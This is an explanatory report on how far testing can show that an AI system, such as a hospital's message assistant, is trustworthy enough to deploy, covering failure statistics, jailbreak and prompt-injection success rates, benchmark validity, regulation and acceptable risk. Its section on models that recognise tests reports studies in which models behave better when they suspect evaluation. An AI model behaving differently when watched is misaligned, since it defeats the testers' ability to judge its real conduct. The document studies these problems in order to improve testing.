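The hospital would need fewer tests if it started with a well-founded opinion of the model, such as trust in a publisher whose earlier models all proved reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if *n* products out of *n* have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the publisher's methods, the probability that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes out of eight, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the ninth model is unreliable. The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and nobody has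 a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

Another way is to have a second model check the first. Suppose each model makes a dangerous mistake with one message in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would fail on the same message only once in a million. But some messages are hard for any model. Suppose all the mistakes occur in the hardest 1% of messages, and each model independently fails on a tenth of these. Each still fails once in 1,000 messages, but they fail together once in 10,000, 100 times as often as in the first calculation. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, a second version improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

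### Driverless cars

Driverless cars suit these calculations because crashes are easier to count than bad medical advice. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

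Measuring a fleet's death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. After *x* deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimated rate. A margin of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. The safer the cars are, the longer this takes. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety by test-driving alone before releasing them.

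Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a company statement that gives the reduction as 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The margin of error for 185 crashes is about 14%, so luck cannot explain a difference this large.

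The comparison with human drivers is less certain than the count of Waymo's crashes, because it depends on which drivers and roads the company chose. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer crashes where they now drive.

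The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national average rate, drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. They were also right about the order of events, since Waymo collected most of this evidence while already carrying passengers.

These miles don't show how hard the cars are to hack. The cars could have had an undiscovered security hole for all 271 million of them. Crash statistics also treat each crash as a separate event, but an attacker who learned to control one car might be able to control every car with the same software on the same day. Kalra and Paddock listed crashes caused by cyberattacks among the new risks of driverless cars, but their mileage calculations do not cover them.

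### Repeated attacks

Suppose the hospital now hires security testers, who send the assistant 3,000 attack messages and fail each time to extract a patient's record. If the rule of three applied, the hospital could conclude that an attack succeeds at most 0.1% of the time. For accidents, the hospital would multiply this rate by the number of messages. For attacks, it also has to consider how often one person can try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

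1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is 99.3%. A program could send 5,000 messages in an afternoon and make up only 2.5% of the hospital's daily traffic. To keep the attacker's chance below 5% over 5,000 attempts, the hospital would need *p* to be no higher than about one in 100,000. Establishing that would take roughly 300,000 attack tests without a single success.

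After the first success, the attacker can repeat the working message at will, so the original 0.1% no longer matters. The hospital can limit *k* by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages. It can also limit repeat attacks by watching for leaks and disconnecting the assistant when it finds one.

Even these figures overstate what the hospital's test can prove, because the rule of three requires the test messages to be a fair sample of those the assistant will receive. The hospital can sample ordinary messages from its records, but it has no comparable collection of future attacks because attackers, as Qi and colleagues stress, keep changing their methods. Random testing would also almost certainly miss a dangerous phrase that appears once in a trillion messages, whereas an attacker can search for it systematically.

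### Herley's argument

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the premise that one successful attack proves a system is insecure, but no observation can prove it is secure. Even after many failed attacks, a successful one may just not have happened yet.

It follows that nobody can refute the claim that a particular precaution is necessary for security. Suppose a consultant tells the hospital that its assistant is insecure unless staff change their passwords every month. To prove the consultant wrong, the hospital would need an example of a system that is secure without monthly changes, and it can never observe that a system is secure. Ten years without a break-in would not be enough. (Herley mentions using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident.)

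Claims that a precaution is sufficient are different, because one successful attack refutes them. If the consultant says that a certain filter will stop outsiders from reading patients' records, and an outsider gets past it and reads one, the claim was false. So at least some claims about security can be tested.

Herley mainly worries that organisations can easily find reasons to add precautions but never find evidence for dropping them. The precautions pile up, and nobody can tell which ones matter most. Someone who followed the usual advice to have a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. In a survey, 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice was most important for ordinary users.

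One could reply that security has degrees, and that people can measure how much an attack costs. Herley partly accepts this, and writes that probabilities become very useful once analysts assume attackers with realistic knowledge and budgets. He also explains that people can make a claim testable by stating the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. For example, the hospital could claim that, among staff who receive fraudulent emails, those with a second login step will lose control of fewer accounts. The claim would be false if they lost just as many as staff without it.

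Researchers have measured the effort an attack takes since at least the 1990s. A 1996 *Conference Report* describes a Swedish experiment in which students tried to break into a computer system. The times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. On that model, an attacker would have a 22% chance of getting in within one hour and an 86% chance within eight. These estimates are more useful than calling the system insecure, but they apply only to students with similar skills and to the system as it was that week.

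Cryptographers measure the effort an attack requires more precisely. NIST's *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* found no reported attack on any of the finalists in the competition for a new American cipher. NIST therefore compared them partly by attacks on weakened versions, and by how much computing, memory and information each attack needed. It used the gap between the strongest version anyone had attacked and the full cipher as a rough "security margin". NIST was cautious about this measure because a weakened cipher is a different cipher, though it noted that attacks improve with time.

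These measurements put an upper limit on how secure a system is, whereas a buyer would like a lower limit. The easiest known attack shows that breaking a system takes no more than a certain amount of effort, but somebody may later find an easier one, as happened with the HAWK signature method in July 2026. Herley's asymmetry therefore still holds despite the reply, although the hospital is better off knowing that an attack took experts 40 hours than knowing only that it is possible. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) builds on the same asymmetry to argue that security claims should develop as scientific theories do, with each counterexample leading to a more accurate claim.

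### Measuring resistance to attack

AI developers increasingly report how the success rate of attacks rises with the number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, does this for prompt injection. When the model was working on code, no attack succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through the screen, with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, and additional safeguards lowered this only to 57.1%. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the card is now more useful as an example of how to report attacks than as a guide to how well current models resist them.

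The simple formula overestimates the attacker's success in these tests. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The attacker instead failed in more than a fifth of cases, probably because some situations were much harder to exploit than others. A hospital therefore cannot work out its risk from a single-attempt rate, and should ask for the results after many attempts in a setting like its own.

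Public contests involve far more attempts than most companies could arrange themselves. In a 2025 contest supported by the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents based on 22 models to break their rules. Andy Zou and colleagues reported that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded, only about 3% of the total, but that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

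The UK institute also measures how long experts take to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The institute could measure this large improvement even though it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But once someone has found a jailbreak, anyone who receives a copy can use it in seconds.

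Many hours of unsuccessful attacks by experts can also be misleading. Before publishing its work on classifiers in early 2025, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. The company then let the public attack a second version, which refused fewer harmless requests, for a week. Over about 3,700 hours of attempts, four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because the versions differed, the second result does not strictly refute the first, but a buyer who had relied on the first result would have been too confident about the second version.

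In October 2025, MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published a draft benchmark that measures how much a model's safety declines under attack. It scores models on dangerous requests, then again after adding well-known jailbreaks. Across 39 text models, the average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points. Because every model faces the same attacks, buyers can compare models, which they cannot do by comparing hours of effort by different teams. But developers can train their models to resist familiar attacks, so a small decline is poor evidence that a model will resist new ones.

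The hospital could combine these measures in a claim specific enough to test. For example, its testers might report that in November 2026 two experienced people, limited to the public message line and 5,000 attempts, spent 40 hours trying to read another patient's record and failed. This claim would not cover an employee with access to the server, and a new attack published in December could make it obsolete. But the hospital would know what its testers had tried, and could have the same people spend another 40 hours testing after each change to the assistant.

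## Whether test results hold in real use

Suppose the hospital's own staff had written all 3,000 test messages for its AI assistant, in full sentences with correct spelling. The clean result would support a claim only about tidy messages from hospital staff. Even three million more such messages would not show how the assistant responds to patients who write in a hurry or in a second language. Psychologists would say the test lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or, for an AI system, safety.

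### From "safe" to a score

Suppose also that the publisher of the hospital's model reports a score of 98% on a safety benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. The benchmark's makers had no direct way to test whether a model is safe, so they listed harms, wrote prompts that might lead a model to cause them, graded the replies and turned the grades into a score. Each step can leave out something that matters to the hospital.

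A safety test might check only for harms involving weapons, crime, hate speech and suicide. A model that tells people with chest pain to wait a month could still pass, because the test doesn't cover delayed treatment.

Test prompts may differ from what people type, and small differences in wording can change the answer. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, nearly identical questions about the importance of family. The answers varied with whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson got more reliable results by asking each question in several wordings. A benchmark that uses only one wording per harm may partly measure how models react to that wording.

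The grader, often another AI model, makes mistakes of its own. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are harmful, and the grader catches 80% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The benchmark will then show a harm rate of

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2.6%

If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to about 1.8%, and more than half of the flagged replies are false alarms. The definition of a failure can affect the measured rate even more than the grader's mistakes do. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

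Finally, the score depends on which responses count as safe. Benchmarks made up of dangerous requests usually count refusals, so a model that refuses everything gets 100%. But on the hospital's message line, refusing to deal with a patient who describes an overdose is one of the most dangerous things the assistant could do.

Johnson lists several checks for people who design benchmarks, including whether the test looks reasonable and whether its results match other results. A hospital could easily make the second check by running five models on the benchmark and on a few thousand of its own old messages. If the models with higher benchmark scores make as many dangerous mistakes with the messages as the others, the hospital should ignore the benchmark.

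Many benchmarks give their users little help in judging whether results will hold in real use. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half aimed to measure an abstract property, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the others could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. The review judged what researchers had written about their tests, and a poorly described test may still be a good one, but a buyer who has only the description cannot tell.

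### Safety scores and general ability

A safety benchmark can also turn out to measure something other than safety, such as a model's general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues checked for this problem. They reduced dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to one capability score per model, which accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relation.

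Scores on a test of moral judgement and a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions each had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. Scores for some other properties, including bias and the tendency to flatter users, did not rise with capability. More capable models were rated less safe on a test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, because they knew more.

A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark useless to a hospital. A model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers, and patients benefit whatever the reason. The correlation matters more when a developer presents a higher score as the result of its safety work. A rough check is to predict the safety score *s* from the capability score *c*:

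*s* = *a* + *b* · *c* + *r*

Here *a* and *b* come from the results of many models, and *r* is the part of the safety score that capability does not explain. Suppose *a* is 20 and *b* is 0.8. The expected safety score is then 76 for a model with a capability score of 70, and 84 for a successor with a capability score of 80. If both models score as expected, *r* is zero for each, and higher capability explains the successor's eight-point gain in safety.

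In the 2025 contest to make AI agents break their rules, Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between an agent's resistance to attack and its model's size or capability. The hospital therefore cannot assume that buying the most capable model will solve its security problem.

### The product under test and the product in use

Even a valid test can test the wrong thing. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters look for (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact,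 and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or out of date.

According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its developer interface, which other companies use to build products on the model. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the public web interface.

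If the web and developer interfaces gave comparable results, the safeguards missing from the developer interface cannot explain most of Claude's errors. A paired test would make the dispute easier to settle. The researchers would send the same few hundred questions through both interfaces on the same day and publish both sets of answers. Both sets would be useful, because a voter who uses the Claude app needs the web results, while a newspaper building its own election chatbot on Claude needs the developer interface results.

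Earlier in the year Anthropic had published more reassuring results from its own test. Given more than 600 prompts about the midterms, two of its older models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, and the company concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But a model that searches this often could still give many wrong answers, because it can find an old page or misread a new one.

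The same disagreement had come up before the previous presidential election. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test in which most testers judged about half of the answers from several models inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 claimed that Californians could vote by text message. Meta objected that Llama 2 was meant for developers and that the public would use a different product.

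These disputes raise the question of when evidence from one version of a system applies to another. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the EU's AI Act has no test for this when a high-risk system stands alone instead of being part of a regulated product. European rules on medical devices include such a test, which lets a manufacturer use clinical data from another device if it can show that the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent and if it has enough access to the other device's data to support the claim.

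The hospital would probably fail a similar test if it relied on the publisher's results, which cover the model without the hospital's filters or calendar. Papakonstantinou and colleagues find this gap almost everywhere in AI testing. They distinguish a system's outputs, such as its answers and refusals in a test, from its outcomes, meaning what happens to people once an organisation uses it. The assistant's draft is an output, while the outcome is whether the patient reaches a doctor in time, which also depends on how carefully a tired nurse reads the draft.

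### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the one from the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

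Those models are now old, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that models get better at detecting tests as they become more capable. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview also described signs inside the network that the model sometimes suspected a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and some evidence suggests that it does. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that METR, an outside evaluator, has concluded that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough by itself.

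The hospital's test would provide less evidence if the assistant recognised some of the messages as tests. Suppose it recognised 80% of the 3,000 messages and was more careful with those. Only the other 600 would be evidence of how it treats patients, and the upper limit on dangerous replies would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 1,000 a day.

A model's ability to recognise a test is probably a smaller problem for some failures than for others. A model that cannot tell "the 3rd" from "the 30th" will misread the date whether or not it recognises the test. Recognition matters more when a model can behave well but sometimes doesn't, for instance when it claims to have checked a patient's record but hasn't. It is therefore more important to keep a model from recognising a test of honesty than a test of reading dates.

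The best protection is to make the test the same as real use. For a month before launch, the hospital could have the assistant draft replies to every incoming message while staff answered the patients themselves, and then compare the two sets of replies. Because the messages would be real, they would contain no clue that this was a test. Bookings are harder to test this way because the assistant would need a copy of the calendar that it could change without affecting anyone, and the lack of any other activity in that copy might reveal that it was a test.

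### Changes after approval

A test result also goes out of date when the system changes, as happened during the election project. Over the whole project, the seven AI products cited social media more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often. By the time NPR reported the results, Microsoft said it had already improved Copilot's election answers. A single round of testing in the summer would have missed these changes.

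The AI Act deals with this problem through the idea of a substantial modification. Before a high-risk system goes on the European market, its provider has to show that it meets the act's requirements, including those for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A later change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment. If the hospital were in the EU and its assistant counted as high-risk, the rule might work as follows:

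| Event | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The hospital changes the colour of the message window | No, because compliance and purpose stay the same |
| The provider retrains the model every month, as its original assessment described | No, because the assessment covered the change |
| The provider replaces the model with a different one, without having planned to | Yes, if this affects compliance |
| The hospital starts using the assistant to decide who gets a bed | Yes, because this is a new purpose |
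| An epidemic changes what patients write about | No, because nobody has changed the system |

The third event is the hardest to judge. The act defines a change as substantial if compliance "is affected", but Recital 128, part of the act's explanatory introduction, mentions changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. Nobody can know whether a new model affects accuracy without testing it, so the recital's wording is safer for patients, but it could require a full assessment after almost every update.

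A system can become less trustworthy without any modification when the patients it assesses change. Ferrario describes a hypothetical emergency department whose AI system sorts patients by priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease brings in patients unlike those in the original data. The provider responds with about a month of overnight retraining and adds new fairness rules and explanations, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not supervise. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is still the same. Clinicians notice that the explanations have become almost identical for different patients and want a full reassessment. The provider has also sold licences to eleven other institutions, which could face the same question.

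Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function and its commitments, and fulfils those commitments to the same degree. The provider writes the commitments down in advance, and they cover things such as accuracy, fairness and explanation. By this standard, the emergency department probably has a new system, even if its accuracy is stable, because the provider added commitments that the original assessment did not include.

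The proposal's weak point is that Ferrario would summarise the "degree" in a single number. Like any average, that number could stay the same if a faster response offset worse explanations. Applied strictly, the standard would also count the system as new after every unplanned improvement. The hospital would do better to set a separate minimum for each commitment, rerun the relevant tests after every change, and treat the system as unapproved if it falls below any minimum.

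### The reliability of agents

Some researchers have tried to measure properties that matter in use but don't appear in an ordinary score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton start from the observation that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, often fail in practice despite high accuracy in tests. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from engineering fields where failures can kill, and define 12 measures for them. The hospital could examine its assistant in the same way:

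| Dimension | What it means | A test for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result when it repeats a task | Send the same booking request ten times |
| Robustness | Small changes in wording or conditions do little damage | Reword the request, or make the calendar respond slowly |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches how often it is right | Compare its stated confidence with its errors |
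| Safety | The agent keeps to its limits, and its failures do little harm | Count the forbidden actions and rate the harm from each failure |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two existing benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of simulated customer service. Accuracy rose considerably from older models to newer ones, but reliability improved only a little. Developers have since released several stronger models, so the exact scores are out of date. The method is still useful because it separates failures that need different remedies.

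An accuracy score does not show whether an assistant repeats the same errors. Suppose two assistants each get 10% of dates wrong. Assistant A always fails on the same messages, while B fails at random. If the hospital runs every message twice, A will be either right both times or wrong both times on each message. The probability of this for B is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

The hospital could improve B by running each message three times and taking the majority answer. At least two of the three attempts would have to fail for the result to be wrong, and the probability of that is

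3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but this takes three times as much computing. Repetition would not reduce A's errors, but they are easier to find. If they all involve dates without a month, staff can handle those messages themselves. But consistency is not always a virtue, because an assistant can make the same dangerous mistake every time.

### Tests that nobody has published

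Models can also do better in a test than in use because they have already seen the questions. In July 2026 NIST opened a platform for testing models on private data. Organisations can supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring, then publishes the results with a measure of their uncertainty. The platform started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, all three tests involve analysing images, for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

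Keeping test data private prevents a model from doing well by remembering the answers, but it does not make the test relevant to other tasks. NIST's *FAQs* warn that users should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible once the platform has many more datasets and tasks. A hospital could get more relevant results by supplying its own messages and having NIST test several models on them. However, NIST will accept very few new tests in the first of its four planned phases of expansion. NIST would also test only the models, so the hospital would still have to test its own filters and calendar connection.

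NIST has also drafted a method for organisations that want to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage process that starts from the organisation's objectives instead of a standard benchmark. NIST (2026) asked for comments from people who buy AI systems and read test reports, as well as people who run tests. Comments closed on 6 October.

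### Watching the system in use

No test before launch can cover an epidemic that has not happened yet, so a hospital has to keep measuring an AI system's performance after launch. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with medicines, whose makers and regulators continue to collect reports of side effects after approval. They find that the United States has no general requirement for organisations to check that an AI system still meets the conditions under which they approved it. The EU's AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, partly with data from the organisations that use them.

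AI developers can monitor use on a large scale. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, and requests that broke the company's rules on elections about 0.002%. The last figure is a rough estimate, since it would represent only about five conversations even if all 250,000 were American.

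This analysis is good evidence of what people ask, and a company that knows how voters phrase their questions can write more realistic tests. But these percentages do not measure how many of Claude's answers were right, which is what the nonprofit tested. A log of conversations also cannot show whether anyone missed a deadline because of a wrong answer.

The hospital faces the same difficulty with rare errors. Suppose a doctor reads 300 randomly chosen messages a day, along with their replies. If one message in 1,000 describes a possible heart attack, and the assistant wrongly marks 0.9% of those messages as routine, the doctor will see such a mistake about once a year. By then, the assistant will have made more than 600 of them.

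Starting from the outcomes would be quicker. Every week, the hospital could list the patients it had admitted with heart attacks, look up any messages they had sent in the days before, and check how the assistant had marked them. A doctor could do this in an hour or two, and one patient who wrote about "tightness" and got a routine appointment would be enough to start an investigation. The method would miss patients who went to another hospital or died at home, and it would not show how often the assistant raised a false alarm. To check for false alarms, the hospital would still need the daily random sample, which is large enough to catch common mistakes.

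## Deciding whether a system is trustworthy enough to deploy

Suppose a hospital's monitoring shows that its AI assistant marks 0.9% of messages about possible heart attacks as routine. The hospital receives about 200 such messages a day, so the assistant misses nearly two a day. More testing could make the figure more precise, but it couldn't establish whether two misses a day is few enough.

To decide whether to deploy the assistant, the hospital has to specify what it will use the assistant for, how much residual risk it will accept (the risk left after all safeguards are in place) and who is entitled to accept it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, assumes no universal level of acceptable risk. It limits every claim of trustworthiness to a particular system, set of tasks, environment and body of evidence.

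The question of who may accept the risk is easy to overlook because the people who accept it often do not bear it themselves. The hospital's managers save money if the assistant works, but a patient with chest pain may not know the assistant exists and cannot choose another message line.

### Four standards for the threshold

The simplest standard is an absolute failure rate. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) mentions an architect of driver-assistance systems who aims for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. At the hospital's rate of about 8,300 messages an hour, that would allow one dangerous reply in 830 billion messages, a rate nobody could verify. The hospital's limit is one in 100,000, or two a day. The assistant misses heart attacks in 0.9 of every 100,000 messages, so it would just pass if it made no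 other dangerous mistakes.

An absolute limit is clear, and a seller cannot easily dispute it afterwards. But someone still has to explain why two dangerous replies a day are acceptable and three are not.

A second standard requires the new system to be no worse than present practice. French railway engineers call this *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall". Suppose that nurses missed 2% of heart-attack messages when they sorted them without the assistant:

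| Messages describing a possible heart attack | Number a day | Nurses miss | The assistant misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention pain | 190 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Do not mention pain | 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| All | 200 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The assistant makes fewer than half as many mistakes as nurses overall, but four times as many with patients who do not mention pain. Those patients could reasonably object that they are being made worse off for other people's benefit, so the hospital should require the assistant to be no worse than nurses for either group. This comparison also depends on knowing how often nurses made mistakes, which a hospital may never have measured, and it sets a low standard where current practice is bad.

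British safety law mostly uses a third standard, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine, this has meant that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Regulators usually also set an upper limit on risk, which no saving can justify exceeding.

Suppose 600 messages a day contain "tightness" or "pressure", and sending them to nurses would prevent 1.2 of the 1.8 daily misses. At a minute per message and $50 an hour, this would cost $500 a day, or about $420 per miss prevented. The hospital plainly has to do it. Having nurses recheck all 200,000 messages would cost about $167,000 a day and prevent at most the other 0.6 misses, at roughly $280,000 each. If one miss in 50 led to a death, that would be about $14 million per life saved. Whether this is grossly disproportionate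 depends on how much the hospital ought to spend to save a life, which is a moral and political question.

The last standard is whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which regulators also consider when they approve a medicine with serious side effects. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, developers should have to provide evidence of good outcomes as well as of harm avoided. If faster replies bring ten heart patients a day to hospital several hours sooner, the assistant easily meets this standard. If it writes canteen menus no better than the cook, even a small risk of getting an allergen wrong is not worth taking.

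This standard is too lenient on its own. The assistant would pass it even without the $500 precaution, because it helps ten patients and harms two. The hospital would do better to apply the standards together. It could reject any assistant that exceeds the absolute limit or does worse than nurses for either group, then require every reasonably practicable precaution, and finally consider whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. On these figures, the assistant fails without the precaution. With it, misses among patients who do not mention pain fall to about 0.4 a day, which only matches the nurses.

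### What the rules require

None of the main rules sets a numerical limit for the hospital. NIST leaves thresholds to human judgement and says that a decision to deploy should weigh risks, impacts, costs and benefits, with advice from "a broad set of interested parties". A hospital could follow all of this guidance and still choose almost any limit.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to test the system against thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider makes it first, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems the provider may also assess its own compliance without an outside body. The act looks stricter than the British standard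 in one respect, because its duty to reduce risk through design is limited by feasibility but does not mention cost.

The timetable for these duties has been in dispute. The act as adopted in 2024 applied most of them from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues still gave the August 2026 date in July 2026. A European hospital buying an assistant in late 2026 would be wise to put the requirements in its contract, so that they bind the seller whichever date applies.

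The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under its voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced models set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must make these criteria measurable and write them in advance, so that they cannot relax a limit because a finished model has failed it. A developer should release a model only if every risk it has identified is acceptable by these criteria. The code requires every such developer to consider four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meeting the criteria for these risks does not show that a model is accurate enough for a particular use, such as detecting heart attacks.

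Deployment criteria written in advance help only while they stay in force. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to that level for cyberattacks. The new rules may be stricter, and the company had already added monitoring that increased its computing costs by about 20%. But a developer that sets its own limits can also change them, and outsiders need to see both versions to tell whether the limits became stricter or looser.

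### Whether acceptable risk makes a system trustworthy

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU AI Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The act promises trustworthy AI, but its procedure only has experts decide that certain risks are acceptable. Citing research that suggests trust in institutions is more complicated than this, they doubt that the procedure will produce trust. People could end up trusting bad systems or distrusting good ones.

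A remote clinic has no staff at weekends, so messages sent on Friday night wait until Monday. The clinic might reasonably accept the risk of using an assistant that misses 5% of heart attacks, because without it, all of them would be missed for two days. A city hospital with nurses on duty should reject the same assistant, even though it would be equally accurate there. The clinic's patients have reason to use the assistant, but they would be foolish to ignore chest pain because it told them to wait.

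The objection is right that accepting a risk does not make a system trustworthy, because an official can accept a risk by mistake, under pressure or on behalf of people who would have refused. But no system is free of risk, so anyone who calls a system trustworthy has to assume that some level of risk is low enough to accept. The AI Act's approach is easier to defend if "acceptable" means acceptable to the people who bear the risk and are accurately informed about it, but the act's wording does not require that.

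### A safety case for the assistant

Once the hospital has chosen its limits, it has to show that the assistant meets them. Engineers in several dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

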